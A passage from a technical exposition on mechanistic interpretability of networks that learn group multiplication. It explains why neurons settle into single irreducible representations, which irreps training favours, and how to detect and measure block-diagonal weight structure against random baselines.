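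A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. The account requires the two input values to cancel when $ab$ is in the coset, but does not specify how large their sum is otherwise. It requires lower output weights on the coset but does not specify their sizes, and it omits the output biases. The program has to use the worst case for everything unspecified, and the resulting margin was smaller than the possible error. Training networks without biases did not help. The original matrix account does not explain the ReLU step, so it provides no idealised network to start from.

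A guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also could not obtain useful bounds on the loss, even with their own explanation.

### Two groups with the same characters

Another approach is to compare two groups that have the same characters, so that any difference between the trained networks must come from something else. In June 2026 an independent researcher tried this with a small one-layer transformer and two groups of 104 elements. One is the symmetry group of a 52-sided polygon, and the other is a dicyclic group. Each has 25 two-dimensional irreps. All of the polygon group's are of real type, but 13 of the dicyclic group's are quaternionic. The groups also have different subgroups.

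To look for cosets, the researcher trained a linear classifier to predict the coset of $ab$ from the network's activity. Over 105 pairs of runs, it did no better on average than a classifier that received only the irreps the network used. The researcher counted this as evidence against the coset explanation, but a coset circuit would give the same result, because its indicators also lie in the sectors of those irreps. The test also covered only normal subgroups, while the circuits for permutations rely mainly on subgroups that are not normal.

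A second measurement compared how well full irrep matrices and characters alone explain the scores. In an earlier version with 27 pairs of runs, the two groups did not differ significantly. With 105 pairs, the matrices explained an additional 6.3 per cent of the variance for the polygon group and 3.8 per cent for the dicyclic group. The researcher had predicted a larger gain for the dicyclic group and could not explain the result.

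The clearest difference was in training time, which neither account covers. The polygon networks generalised in 129 of 138 runs, after about 22,000 passes on average, and the dicyclic networks in 112 of 138, after about 40,000. Networks with one hidden layer also learned the polygon group faster. However, in four pairs of runs with a transformer four times as wide, the two groups took about equally long, so the gap may be due to the original model's small size.

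## How each neuron comes to use one irreducible representation

In the networks that multiply permutations, nearly every neuron's weights lie in one symmetry sector, whether we describe the circuit with matrices or with cosets. The gradient argument for symmetric weights does not explain this, because no single neuron's weights are symmetric. In addition modulo 15, for example, a neuron's weights from the first input might be $\cos(24^\circ a+\varphi)$. Replacing $a$ by $a+1$ shifts the wave by 24 degrees, giving different weights in the same sector. Blocks can therefore arise in a second way, in which each neuron settles in one sector and the blocks appear when we group the neurons by sector.

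He and colleagues prove that neurons settle in this way in a two-layer network with a squared activation. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network gives answer $c$ the score

$$f(c)=\frac{s}{m}\sum_{\text{neurons}} r(c)\,\big(p(a)+q(b)\big)^2 .$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons and $s$ is a positive scale. Each neuron has its own input weight vectors $p$ and $q$ and output weight vector $r$, each with one entry per group element.

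### The group Fourier transform of a neuron's weights

For a group of $n$ elements, the Fourier coefficient of $p$ at an irrep $\rho$ of dimension $d_\rho$ is the matrix

$$\hat p_\rho=\frac1n\sum_g p(g)\,\rho(g^{-1}),\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(g)=\sum_\rho d_\rho\operatorname{tr}\big(\hat p_\rho\,\rho(g)\big)$$

recovers the weights. For the two-element group, the coefficients are half the sum and half the difference of the two weights. In general, the coefficient at the trivial irrep is the mean weight, and a neuron lies in one sector exactly when all its coefficients except one are zero.

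The irreps here are complex, so rotation by 24 degrees per unit counts as two irreps, $e^{i24^\circ x}$ and its conjugate $e^{-i24^\circ x}$. Real weights always use an irrep and its conjugate equally, so "one irrep" means an irrep together with its conjugate, if the two differ.

### The energy that training increases

The loss is cross-entropy, which for one pair of inputs equals $-f(ab)+\log\sum_c e^{f(c)}$. When all scores are close to zero, the logarithm is approximately $\log n$ plus the average score, so training raises the right answer's score relative to the average. Each score is a sum over neurons, so the approximate loss is also a sum over neurons, and each neuron trains independently of the others.

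Expanding the square for one neuron gives $p(a)^2+q(b)^2+2p(a)q(b)$. For a fixed $a$, the product $ab$ runs through the whole group as $b$ varies, so $p(a)^2$ raises all answers equally on average and has no effect on the approximate loss. The same is true of $q(b)^2$. Only the product $p(a)q(b)$ matters. If $\bar r$ is the mean of $r$, the neuron's part of the loss is a negative multiple of

$$\Omega=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{a,b}\big(r(ab)-\bar r\big)\,p(a)\,q(b)=\sum_{\rho\ne\text{trivial}}d_\rho\operatorname{tr}\big(\hat r_\rho^{\,*}\,\hat q_\rho\,\hat p_\rho\big),$$

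where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. He and colleagues call $\Omega$ the energy. It measures how well the product of a neuron's input weights matches its output weight at $ab$. The second form shows that coefficients of different irreps never multiply each other.

During the first stage of training, each of $p$, $q$ and $r$ has length 1 and only its direction changes. Gradient flow then gives

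$$\frac{d\hat p_\rho}{dt}\;\propto\;\hat q_\rho^{\,*}\,\hat r_\rho-n\,\Omega\,\hat p_\rho$$

for each nontrivial irrep, with similar equations for $\hat q_\rho$ and $\hat r_\rho$. The first term makes a coefficient grow if the other two coefficients at the same irrep are large and match it. The second keeps the length fixed, and it shrinks all irreps at the same relative rate when $\Omega$ is positive. This shared shrinkage is the only interaction between irreps.

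### One irrep and one direction within it

The energy is cubic in the weights, while the constraint on their length is quadratic. Suppose a neuron's squared length is split equally between two one-dimensional irreps, with all the coefficients matching. Each irrep then contributes $(1/2)^{3/2}\approx0.35$ of the energy it could contribute alone. Together they give only 0.71 of that energy, so the energy is higher when all the weight is in one irrep.

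The same reasoning applies within a matrix coefficient. When the three coefficients at an irrep match, $\operatorname{tr}(\hat r^*\hat q\hat p)$ is the sum of the cubes of their singular values, while the constraint fixes the sum of the squares. The trace is largest when only one singular value is nonzero, so each coefficient has rank one.

He and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 over random initial directions, every neuron converges to such a state:

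- Every coefficient vanishes except those at one nontrivial irrep and its conjugate.
- The three coefficients that remain have rank one.
- They align across the layers. With positive factors of proportionality,

$$\hat r\propto\hat q\,\hat p,\qquad \hat p\propto\hat q^{\,*}\hat r,\qquad \hat q\propto\hat r\,\hat p^{\,*}.$$

The alignment means that three unit vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$ describe the whole neuron:

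$$\hat p\propto vw^*,\qquad \hat q\propto uv^*,\qquad \hat r\propto uw^* .$$

For permutations of five objects, a neuron has 360 weights. If it ends up using only the standard irrep, each of its vectors is a direction in four dimensions, so nine numbers specify all 360 weights. The irreps of a commutative group have dimension 1, so the vectors reduce to phases, and alignment means that the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

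The neurons in Wu and colleagues' circuits for permutations have exactly this form, but their $u$ and $w$ come from the small set of vectors that make the weights constant on cosets. The energy does not favor these vectors, because rotating $u$, $v$ and $w$ separately leaves $\Omega$ unchanged. Neurons that start in random directions therefore end in random directions. So the theorem explains the sectors but not why the weights are constant on cosets. Something it leaves out, such as ReLU or weight decay, must select the special vectors.

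### Ruling out the other resting points

Gradient flow on these spheres always converges to a critical point of the energy, and the proof shows that almost no starting point leads to one of the wrong kind.

The first kind has negative energy, or zero energy with all nontrivial coefficients zero. To exclude these, He and colleagues track the difference between the squared sizes of two of the coefficients at one irrep, for example

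$$\|\hat p_\rho\|^2-\|\hat q_\rho\|^2 .$$

Training multiplies this difference by $\exp(-k\int\Omega\,dt)$, where $k$ is a positive constant. The energy $\Omega$ never decreases, so if it ends negative, it was negative throughout, and any nonzero difference would grow without limit, which is impossible for weights of fixed length. If the energy ends at zero, it was never positive, so the difference cannot have shrunk, yet it must vanish along with the coefficients. Both outcomes therefore require a difference of exactly zero at the start, which random weights almost never have.

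The second kind consists of strict saddles, where some direction still increases the energy to second order. At a critical point with positive energy, a neuron that uses two irreps, or two directions within one irrep, must have equal nonzero singular values. Shifting some length from one direction to another then raises the energy, as in the example with two halves. Critical points with zero energy and some nonzero nontrivial coefficient are also strict saddles. An extension of a known result about gradient descent shows that the starting points that lead to a strict saddle form a set of volume zero, so only the states in the theorem remain.

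### What the theorem assumes

**Small outputs.** The theorem describes gradient flow on the approximate loss as time goes to infinity. He and colleagues bound the squared distance between the true and approximate weights at time $t$ by $s(e^{\kappa t}-1)$, where $\kappa$ is of the order of $s\sqrt n/m$. Reducing $s$ reduces $\kappa$ and the speed of learning by the same factor, so $\kappa t$ is about the same when the pattern has formed, but the factor $s$ in front is smaller. For any fixed group, a small enough $s$ therefore keeps the approximation good until the pattern has formed. The bound does not show that the true weights keep this pattern forever.

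The network trains on all $n^2$ pairs in the multiplication table. There are no unseen pairs, so the theorem can't explain why networks trained on part of the table generalise late.

Ordinary training changes the neurons' directions and scales together, but this analysis separates them into two stages. In the first stage, only the directions change. In the second, the directions are fixed and training adjusts only the scale $s$. If the fixed directions already rank the right answer first for every pair, $s$ grows at least logarithmically and the loss falls to $\varepsilon$ within a time of order $n/\varepsilon$. The proof uses one common scale for all the neurons, but training also succeeded in an experiment with separate scales.

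He and colleagues state the theorem for every finite group, but the rank-one part fails for irreps of quaternionic type. The smallest example is the group of the eight quaternions $\pm1,\pm i,\pm j,\pm k$, which has one two-dimensional irrep. For real weights, the coefficient of this irrep is a real combination of the matrices for $1$, $i$, $j$ and $k$, so it is a quaternion written as a matrix. Every nonzero quaternion has an inverse, so a nonzero coefficient has rank 2, not 1. The argument about cubes suggests that such a neuron still settles in one irrep, with the smallest rank that real weights allow.

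The experiments avoid this exception. One experiment uses a non-commutative group of 21 elements, the maps $x\mapsto 2^jx+k$ modulo 7, which has three one-dimensional irreps and a conjugate pair of three-dimensional ones. Each of the 20 neurons that He and colleagues display ended with one irrep and its conjugate. The second singular value of the coefficients fell towards zero relative to the first, and the network answered every pair correctly.

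### Fifteen elements and 1,024 neurons

The main commutative example in He and colleagues' paper combines addition modulo 3 with addition modulo 5, which gives the same group as addition modulo 15. The group has 14 nontrivial irreducible representations in seven conjugate pairs, and the network has 1,024 neurons.

For commutative groups in which no nontrivial irrep is its own conjugate, He and colleagues prove that a neuron is equally likely to end up using any conjugate pair of irreps. This is because exchanging the neuron's coefficients at two of the pairs changes neither the energy nor the lengths of the weights, and random initialization is as likely to produce the exchanged weights as the original ones.

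With seven pairs, we expect $1024/7\approx146$ neurons for each. The neurons train independently in this approximation, so the standard deviation is about 11, and most pairs should have between 124 and 169 neurons. He et al. found nearly equal numbers of neurons for each pair.

The initial weights decide which pair a particular neuron ends up with. This is easiest to see when all phases match at the start and the input and output coefficients have equal sizes. If $\alpha$ is the size of the largest coefficient and $\beta$ the size of a competitor, then

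$$\frac{\alpha(t)}{\beta(t)}-1=\Big(\frac{\alpha(0)}{\beta(0)}-1\Big)\exp\Big(k\int_0^t\alpha\,dt\Big)$$

for a positive constant $k$. A lead of 5 per cent becomes a factor of 6 by the time the exponential reaches 100. He and colleagues treat the alignment of phases separately, assuming that the neuron already has a single pair, and prove that it too is exponentially fast. When both processes happen at once, a large coefficient with badly matched phases could lose to a smaller one, so initial size alone need not predict the winner.

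### How the neurons' votes add up

To find the network's output, He and colleagues let the two inputs share their weights, $p=q$, which is natural when the order of the inputs does not matter. Up to a constant factor, a trained neuron with frequency $\omega$ and phase $\varphi$ then contributes

$$\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)\,\big(\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi)\big)^2 .$$

The phases are uniformly random across neurons. When we expand the square and average over $\varphi$, every term that still contains $\varphi$ disappears, leaving

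$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(c-a-b)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(c-2a)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(c-2b).$$

The first term comes from the product of the two cosines and favours the right answer. The other two come from their squares and favour $2a$ and $2b$.

The mean of $\cos\omega x$ over the seven frequencies is 1 if $x=0$ and $-1/14$ for every other $x$ modulo 15. For $a=3$ and $b=4$, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Average score |
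|---|---|
| 7, the sum | 0.46 |
| 6 and 8, twice each input | 0.20 |
| Each of the other twelve | −0.07 |

The output at the correct sum is exactly twice as far above the output at the other answers as the false peaks are. In the notation of a general commutative group, the false peaks are at $a^2$ and $b^2$, and the output is proportional to a constant, plus 2 at $ab$, plus 1 at $a^2$, plus 1 at $b^2$. If $a=b$, all three peaks coincide.

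The false peaks depend on the shared weights. With separate weights, the input phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are independent and the output phase is $\varphi+\psi$. The squared terms then keep a phase of $\pm(\varphi-\psi)$, $3\varphi+\psi$ or $\varphi+3\psi$, so they average to zero. The right answer scores 0.5 and every other answer $-0.04$, which doubles the margin. He et al. also describe the false peaks for separate weights, but they derive them only for shared weights. The peaks should fade in a wide enough network with separate weights.

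### The same energy after memorisation

The theorem assumes an untrained network at the start. A network that groks memorises its training pairs first, and it is not obvious that the same analysis applies after that. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) studies this case for a two-layer network trained with squared error.

At first the hidden weights barely move, and the output layer fits the training data using the hidden neurons' random features. If this fit were perfect, the hidden layer would receive no gradient. But weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small, so a gradient proportional to the weight decay remains. In experiments on addition modulo 71, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

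This remaining gradient makes each hidden neuron increase its own energy, the squared size of the correlation between its activity and the correct answers. With a squared activation and the complete table, only the product $p(a)q(b)$ contributes, as explained earlier. Tian's energy is then, up to a constant, the square of the largest $\Omega$ achievable with output weights of length 1 and the same $p$ and $q$. The two analyses therefore lead to nearly the same function, although they start from opposite situations.

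Tian proves that every local maximum of this energy lies in a single irrep or a conjugate pair, and that each irrep has such maxima. Unlike He and colleagues, Tian also considers incomplete tables. These maxima remain if there are enough training pairs, but with too few, other maxima appear that fit the training pairs and do not generalise.

Tian's analysis depends on the neurons learning independently. They do so when the Gram matrix of their activities, which contains the inner product of every two neurons' mean-subtracted activities over the training data, is close to a multiple of the identity. The gradient reaching a neuron then depends only on that neuron's own activity. Tian proves that the matrix has this form for wide layers with random weights and nearly uniform inputs. In runs with 2,048 neurons trained on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 71, the matrix stayed diagonal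 to within 8 per cent.

### Blocks that appear when we sort the neurons

Once each neuron uses one irrep, we can expect blocks instead of a diagonal. The blocks are easiest to see in the Gram matrix of the input weights, whose entry for neurons $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_g p_i(g)\,p_j(g)$. Different sectors are orthogonal, so this entry is zero unless the two neurons use the same irrep or conjugate pair. Grouping the neurons by irrep makes the matrix block-diagonal. In the example with 15 elements, it has seven blocks of about 146 neurons each. Each block has rank 2 because every neuron in it combines the same sine and cosine.

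These blocks need no change of coordinates, only a reordering of the neurons, because inner products are the same in every orthonormal coordinate system.

The recurrent networks described earlier can get their block-diagonal mixing matrices in the same way. *Sequential Group Composition* constructs such a network by taking a two-layer network that multiplies two elements and feeding each output back in as the first input of the next multiplication. The weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is then $\sum_g p_i(g)\,r_j(g)$, which is zero if the two neurons use different irreps.

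With a squared activation, a neuron's activity contains $p(a)^2$ and $q(b)^2$ as well as the product $p(a)q(b)$. For addition modulo an odd number, squaring only doubles the frequency, so neurons with different frequency pairs still have uncorrelated activities, and the Gram matrix of activities has the same blocks. For permutations of five objects, the squares of standard and standard-sign features occupy the same sectors, so a neuron of one type and a neuron of the other can have correlated activities even though their weights are orthogonal.

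He and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Giovanni Marchetti and co-authors that derives Fourier weights without following training. As they summarise it, invariance under a finite group can force a network's learned weights to recover the group Fourier transform. This result helps to explain why Fourier weights appear in different networks, but it assumes the invariance and does not explain how gradient descent finds such weights or how many neurons each irrep gets.

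### Which irreps win

For non-commutative groups, the theories seem to disagree about whether training favours small or large irreps, mostly because some describe which irrep each neuron ends up using and others describe which neurons grow first.

The highest energy that a neuron can reach in an irrep of dimension $d$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Cd}$, where $C$ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for one with a separate conjugate, so small irreps have higher peaks. But each neuron moves toward a peak near its starting point, and random initial weights lie mostly in the sectors of large irreps. For permutations of four objects, the nontrivial irreps have dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 3, so their expected shares of a random neuron's squared length are $1/24$, $4/24$, $9/24$ and $9/24$. In He and colleagues' runs on this group, neurons ended up in the larger irreps more often, despite their lower peaks. They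 attribute this to the larger initial shares but have not proved it.

*Sequential Group Composition* predicts the opposite preference for networks that start from vanishingly small weights and learn to multiply $k$ elements in a row. There the neurons' sizes are free to change. They stay near zero for a long time while their directions improve, and the neurons that best match the remaining error grow large first. The next irrep to appear is the one not yet learned with the highest value of

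$$\frac{\|\hat x_\rho\|^{k+1}}{(C_\rho d_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where $x$ is the vector that encodes the group's identity element, and $\|\hat x_\rho\|$ is the largest singular value of its Fourier coefficient. With one-hot inputs, this size is the same for all nontrivial irreps, so those of low dimension come first. For $k=2$, the formula then reduces to $1/\sqrt{Cd}$, the height of the peaks in He and colleagues' energy. Both predictions can therefore be true of the same landscape. Most neurons may head for large irreps, while the few that head for small ones grow sooner.

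The encoding can easily reverse this order. When $k=2$, doubling the coefficient at one irrep multiplies its score by 8, enough to outweigh a dimension up to 64 times as large. The order also depends on the neurons reaching the highest peak. The theorem identifies that peak but does not show that gradient flow reaches it from a typical start, and Tian's result implies that the other irreps have local maxima too.

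To test the effect of $k$, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues trained networks on the six symmetries of a triangle. The networks learned the one-dimensional sign irrep before the two-dimensional one, and the delay grew as $k$ rose from 2 to 5. The formula predicts that the sign irrep's advantage grows over this range from a factor of 1.4 to 4. But the initial weights were also 10,000 times as large at $k=5$ as at $k=2$, and the learning rate was twice as high, so sequence length was not the only difference between the runs.

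| Setting | Prediction about selection |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues, commutative group, no nontrivial self-conjugate irreps | Every conjugate pair equally likely (proved) |
| He and colleagues, permutations of four objects | Larger irreps more often (observed) |
| *Sequential Group Composition*, one-hot inputs, tiny initial weights | Smaller irreps earlier |
| Tian, after some irreps have been learned | Gradient favours the missing irreps |

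The last row describes a stage that the other theories omit or treat differently. Once neurons have learned some of the irreps, they no longer train independently. Tian proves that the gradient then shifts towards the irreps not yet learned, and that neurons with similar activities push each other apart. The final mix of irreps can therefore differ from the one that independent neurons would produce.

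We can extend the proof of equal chances to two irreps of a non-commutative group if they have the same dimension and type, because exchanging their coefficients still leaves the energy unchanged. In He and colleagues' setting, the two three-dimensional irreps for four objects must therefore be equally likely. Standard and standard-sign for five objects must be too, so the ReLU networks' preference for standard needs another cause, such as the neuron counts that Wu and colleagues propose.

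It is not known how likely a neuron is to settle on an irrep of a given dimension, but a very wide network can answer correctly even if these probabilities are unequal. With separate input weights, $u$, $v$ and $w$ end in independent random directions, by the rotation argument above. Averaging over these directions removes the squared terms and leaves each irrep's character, $\chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$, times a positive number that depends on how many neurons use that irrep. Each nontrivial irrep is used by some neurons, because it has its own local maxima. The characters all reach their maximum together only when $c=ab$, so the right answer scores highest whatever the proportions. This argument applies to groups without quaternionic irreps, when the network is trained on the complete table in the small-output approximation. The proof of correct answers by He and colleagues covers only commutative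 groups, and they list the distribution of irreps in other groups as an open problem. How selection works when a network is trained on only part of the table is also open.

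## How to find and measure the blocks in a trained network

For the networks that multiply group elements, researchers knew in advance how the group acts on the inputs and outputs, so they could measure each sector directly. We usually know less. We may know how the group acts on the inputs but not on the hidden features, or not know the group at all. Each case needs its own method, and each method can find meaningless blocks.

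### When the action on the features is known

To find the part of a weight matrix $W$ that respects the symmetry, average its transformed versions over the group:

$$\bar W=\frac1{|G|}\sum_g\rho(g)\,W\,\rho(g)^{-1}.$$

This is the projection onto the commutant used earlier to analyse a linear layer. If the $\rho(g)$ are orthogonal, $\bar W$ is perpendicular to the remainder $W-\bar W$, so their squared sizes (sums of squared entries) add up to that of $W$. The *symmetric share* is the fraction

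$$s=\frac{\|\bar W\|^2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

For the swap of two coordinates, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\frac{10}{12}\approx83\%.$$

If a layer's inputs and outputs transform differently, we average $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^{-1}$ instead. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole network, splitting all of its parameters into an equivariant part and a perpendicular remainder.

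With 8 interchangeable items, we can compute the group average without adding up 40,320 matrices by replacing each diagonal entry with the mean of the diagonal entries and each off-diagonal entry with the mean of the off-diagonal entries. For large groups without such a formula, we can average over $K$ randomly drawn group elements, which overestimates the share $s$ by $(1-s)/K$ on average.

For a continuous group, we can find the matrices that commute with it by solving linear equations. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) does this for rotations of three-dimensional space about the vertical axis. A matrix $W$ commutes with all of these rotations exactly when it commutes with the matrix $A$ that describes an infinitesimal rotation. The condition $AW-WA=0$ is a set of linear equations in the nine entries of $W$, and its solutions form a three-dimensional space. The nonzero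 singular values of this system measure how strongly the other six directions in the space of matrices break the symmetry. Four have singular value 1 and connect the horizontal plane to the vertical axis. The other two have singular value 2 and stretch one horizontal direction while shrinking another. These two lie inside the horizontal plane's own block, so a block-diagonal matrix can still break the symmetry.

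To see which sectors a matrix connects, we use characters. The matrix

$$P_\lambda=\frac{d_\lambda}{|G|}\sum_g\overline{\chi_\lambda(g)}\,\rho(g)$$

keeps the part of a vector in the sector of irrep $\lambda$ and removes the rest. (If an irrep and its conjugate differ, we add their two projections to get a real matrix.) For the swap, the projections are $(I+P)/2$ and $(I-P)/2$. The part of $W$ that reads from sector $\lambda$ and writes to sector $\mu$ is $P_\mu WP_\lambda$. In the example above, 75 per cent of the squared size goes from sums to sums, and each of the other three parts has 8.3 per cent.

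### What a random matrix would score

A symmetric share is hard to interpret without knowing what share a random matrix would have. Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance are equally likely to point in any direction in weight space, and their projection onto the commutant is equally likely to point in any direction there. Huang and colleagues use this fact about the projection to analyse random equivariant networks. The expected symmetric share is therefore the dimension of the commutant divided by the number of weights. For 8 interchangeable items, that is $2/64$, or about 3 per cent. In this case, the chance of a share above $x$ is $(1-x)^{31}$, so about one random matrix in twenty has a share above 9.2 per cent.

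The share of a layer's squared size inside the diagonal blocks is much less informative. For the 8 items, the blocks for the average and the deviations contain $1+49=50$ of the 64 entries, so they hold about 78 per cent of a random matrix's squared size, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A layer with 85 per cent inside the blocks would therefore be unremarkable.

| Features and symmetry | Symmetric share by chance | Inside the diagonal blocks by chance |
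|---|---|---|
| One swapped pair | 50% | 50% |
| 8 relabelled items | 3.1% | 78% |
| 100 relabelled items | 0.02% | 98% |
| A 10 by 10 table, items relabelled | 0.15% | 33% |
| 64 arrows, rotated together | 11% | 100% |

The last row is the point-cloud example from Zhang. All the arrows belong to one sector, so no weight can fall outside the blocks. Only the symmetric share tests whether the weights have the form $B\otimes I_3$.

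Trained weights are not independent Gaussians, so these figures can be too low. For example, the identity matrix commutes with every matrix, so if a multiple of the identity makes up half of a matrix's squared size, the matrix's symmetric share is at least 50 per cent for every group. A fairer baseline replaces $W$ with $QWQ^\top$ for random orthogonal matrices $Q$. This preserves the eigenvalues and the identity part and changes only the directions in which the matrix acts.

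Searching for the symmetry also raises the chance level. Suppose we suspect that a symmetry swaps 8 features in pairs, but we don't know which pairs. A random matrix has an expected share of 50 per cent for any given pairing, but the best of the 105 possible pairings would typically score about 70 per cent. We therefore have to run the same search on the random baseline as on the trained weights.

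### When the hidden action is unknown

If we know only how the group acts on the inputs, we can estimate the hidden action from the network's activity. Run a set of inputs through the network and store the features as the columns of a matrix $H$. Then transform every input by $g$, run them again and store the new features as $H_g$. The least-squares estimate of the action is

$$A_g=H_gH^{+},$$

where $H^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $H$. The set must contain many more inputs than there are features, because otherwise a perfect fit is possible for any network. Two checks are worth making. $A_g$ should predict the features of new transformed inputs, and $A_gA_h$ should be close to $A_{gh}$.

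Shahverdi and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect such matrices in equivariant networks with identifiable weights. But as shown earlier, a suitable $A_g$ always exists if the features are an invertible linear function of the input. We should therefore fit $A_g$ after a nonlinear activation, preferably using only matrices compatible with that activation.

The traces of the $A_g$ give the multiplicities. If mirroring acts on 64 features with trace 10, then in suitable coordinates 37 features stay the same and 27 change sign. To find such coordinates for a larger group, we need one basis that puts all the $A_g$ into blocks at the same positions, which is called *simultaneous block diagonalisation*.

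*Algorithms for Simultaneous Block Triangularization and Block Diagonalization of Sets of Matrices* (2021) proves that such a basis exists exactly when some matrix $C$ with at least two different eigenvalues commutes with the whole set. One direction is easy to see. If $Cv=cv$, then $C(A_gv)=A_gCv=c\,A_gv$, so $A_g$ maps each eigenspace of $C$ to itself. Panahi, Amaya and colleagues (2021), in *Failure of the simultaneous block diagonalization technique*, describe how to find the basis for symmetric matrices:

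1. Write the conditions $A_gC-CA_g=0$ as linear equations in the entries of $C$, and find all solutions.
2. Take a random combination of the solutions and average it with its own transpose.
3. Use the eigenvectors of the result as the new basis.

When the matrices are noisy, we also accept approximate solutions within a chosen tolerance. The $A_g$ are usually not symmetric, so we add their transposes to the set. For the swap, this procedure recovers the sum and difference coordinates.

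By Schur's lemma, $C$ has the form of an equivariant weight matrix. For real-type irreps, each of its eigenvalues is repeated $d_\lambda$ times, so the block sizes are the dimensions of the irreps. If an irrep occurs several times, the way its sector splits into copies depends on the random combination. We can use characters to tell which blocks are copies of the same irrep. We then rewrite the layer's weights in this basis and measure them as before.

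### Learning the action from short videos

*Unsupervised Learning of Equivariant Structure from Sequences* (Miyato, Koyama and Fukumizu, 2022) is an early demonstration on images. The network learned from sequences of three images without being given the group or the transformation. Each image in a sequence is related to the next by the same transformation, which varies between sequences.

An encoder $\Phi$ turns each image into a 16 by 256 matrix, which we can think of as 256 copies of a 16-dimensional space. For each sequence, the method computes the matrix that best maps the first image's features to the second's,

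$$M=\Phi(s_2)\,\Phi(s_1)^{+}.$$

It then applies $M$ again, and a decoder turns $M\Phi(s_2)$ into a prediction of the third image. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the prediction error, and the loss has no term that encourages block structure.

If the features are equivariant, $M$ depends only on the transformation. Miyato and colleagues tested this by computing $M$ from one sequence and using it to predict another sequence with the same transformation. They compared their method with one where a second network outputs $M$ directly.

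| Images | Own $M$ | Borrowed $M$ | Borrowed $M$ from a second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | 2.74 | 2.87 | 217.73 |
| Moving digits | 6.42 | 15.91 | 64.25 |
| SmallNORB | 31.14 | 44.77 | 53.24 |

On 3DShapes, a set of computer-drawn objects in a coloured room, borrowing made almost no difference. The second network predicted its own sequences slightly better, with a squared prediction error of 2.09, but its matrices were useless for other sequences because they also contained information about the particular images. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys taken from different angles, equivariance was only approximate.

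To find a common basis, Miyato and colleagues searched for a matrix $U$ that makes $V=UMU^{-1}$ block-diagonal for all sequences at once, rather than solving the commutation equations. They treated the 16 coordinates as nodes of a graph, connected according to $|V||V|^\top$, where $|V|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $V$. Separate blocks are then separate pieces of the graph, and the number of pieces equals the number of zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Gradient descent can't optimise this count, so they minimised the sum of the Laplacian's singular values instead.

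The 3DShapes sequences varied five factors: the colours of the wall, floor and object, and the object's size and orientation. The 16 coordinates separated into five sets, of sizes 2, 4, 2, 4 and 4. When only one factor varied, $V$ differed from the identity mainly in one set. When Miyato and colleagues kept one set's part of $V$ and replaced the rest with the identity, the decoded images changed in only one factor. They matched sets to factors by inspection.

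These blocks are in the matrices that describe the hidden action, not yet in the weights. Maschke's theorem guarantees that such matrices split into irreps once the features are equivariant, but not that only one factor acts on each block. For example, if two colours can each move round a colour circle, a two-dimensional irrep could rotate by the sum of the two angles and respond to both. The separation of the factors is therefore an experimental finding. The sets of four probably contain smaller blocks, because the real irreps of commuting rotations have at most two dimensions.

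The evidence has limits. The model was trained and tested on the same 3DShapes images, all showing cubes. For compact, connected and commutative groups, the theory proves only that matrices for the same transformation agree up to a change of coordinates, whereas the experiments found nearly equal matrices. The method also failed on rotating three-dimensional objects, where each turn hides part of the surface, so the next image can't be determined from the current one.

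A direct successor is the method of Koyama, Fukumizu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Fourier Transform*, which covers three levels of knowledge:

- If the group and the transformations are unknown, it uses the method for videos.
- If only the group is known, it fixes the block sizes and estimates each block separately. For cyclic shifts, these are 2 by 2 blocks.
- If each transformation is also known, it fixes the matrices themselves and trains only the encoder and decoder.

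When given the group, the method could also handle objects with hidden parts. In a test of the first level, Koyama and colleagues built signals from seven frequencies, two of them at a tenth of the strength, and distorted the time axis so that an ordinary Fourier transform no longer showed them. The features had room for only five frequencies. They used characters to identify the learned blocks and found that the network kept the dominant frequencies. They also prove that the best equivariant encoder of limited size keeps the irreps with the strongest signal. A sector can therefore be missing because the layer was too small, even though the data contain the symmetry.

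### When the group is unknown

Without a candidate group, we can look for matrices that commute with the weights, but a single weight matrix is not enough. *Approximate Simultaneous Diagonalization of Matrices via Structured Low-Rank Approximation* (2020) notes that, for any $n$ by $n$ matrix, the matrices that commute with it form a space of dimension at least $n$. For a typical weight matrix $W$, they are just the linear combinations of $I, W, W^2$ and so on. If $W$ is symmetric (equal to its transpose), some of them even form an apparent symmetry group, because any matrix that reverses some of $W$'s eigenvectors and leaves the others unchanged is orthogonal and commutes with $W$. A random symmetric 8 by 8 matrix has 256 of these, and they form a group unrelated to any task.

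Blocks shared by several matrices on the same feature space are evidence of real structure, because unrelated matrices usually have no matrix that commutes with all of them except multiples of the identity. Panahi and colleagues tested this on pairs of random networks with up to 50 nodes. They represented each network's connections by a matrix that sends the uniform vector to zero, so each pair was certain to share one trivial block. For most settings, the algorithm split the matrices no further. The exceptions were mainly very sparse or very dense networks, which contain many interchangeable nodes, and networks still close to a regular lattice.

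In a transformer, we could compare the merged key-query matrices of several attention heads in one layer. Between two ordinary layers, we can compare $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$, which both commute with an orthogonal hidden action if the layers are equivariant. But the matrices we compare have to be sufficiently independent. For example, weight decay makes $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ equal in a linear network, as we saw earlier from the equation for their difference, so their agreement would not be evidence of symmetry.

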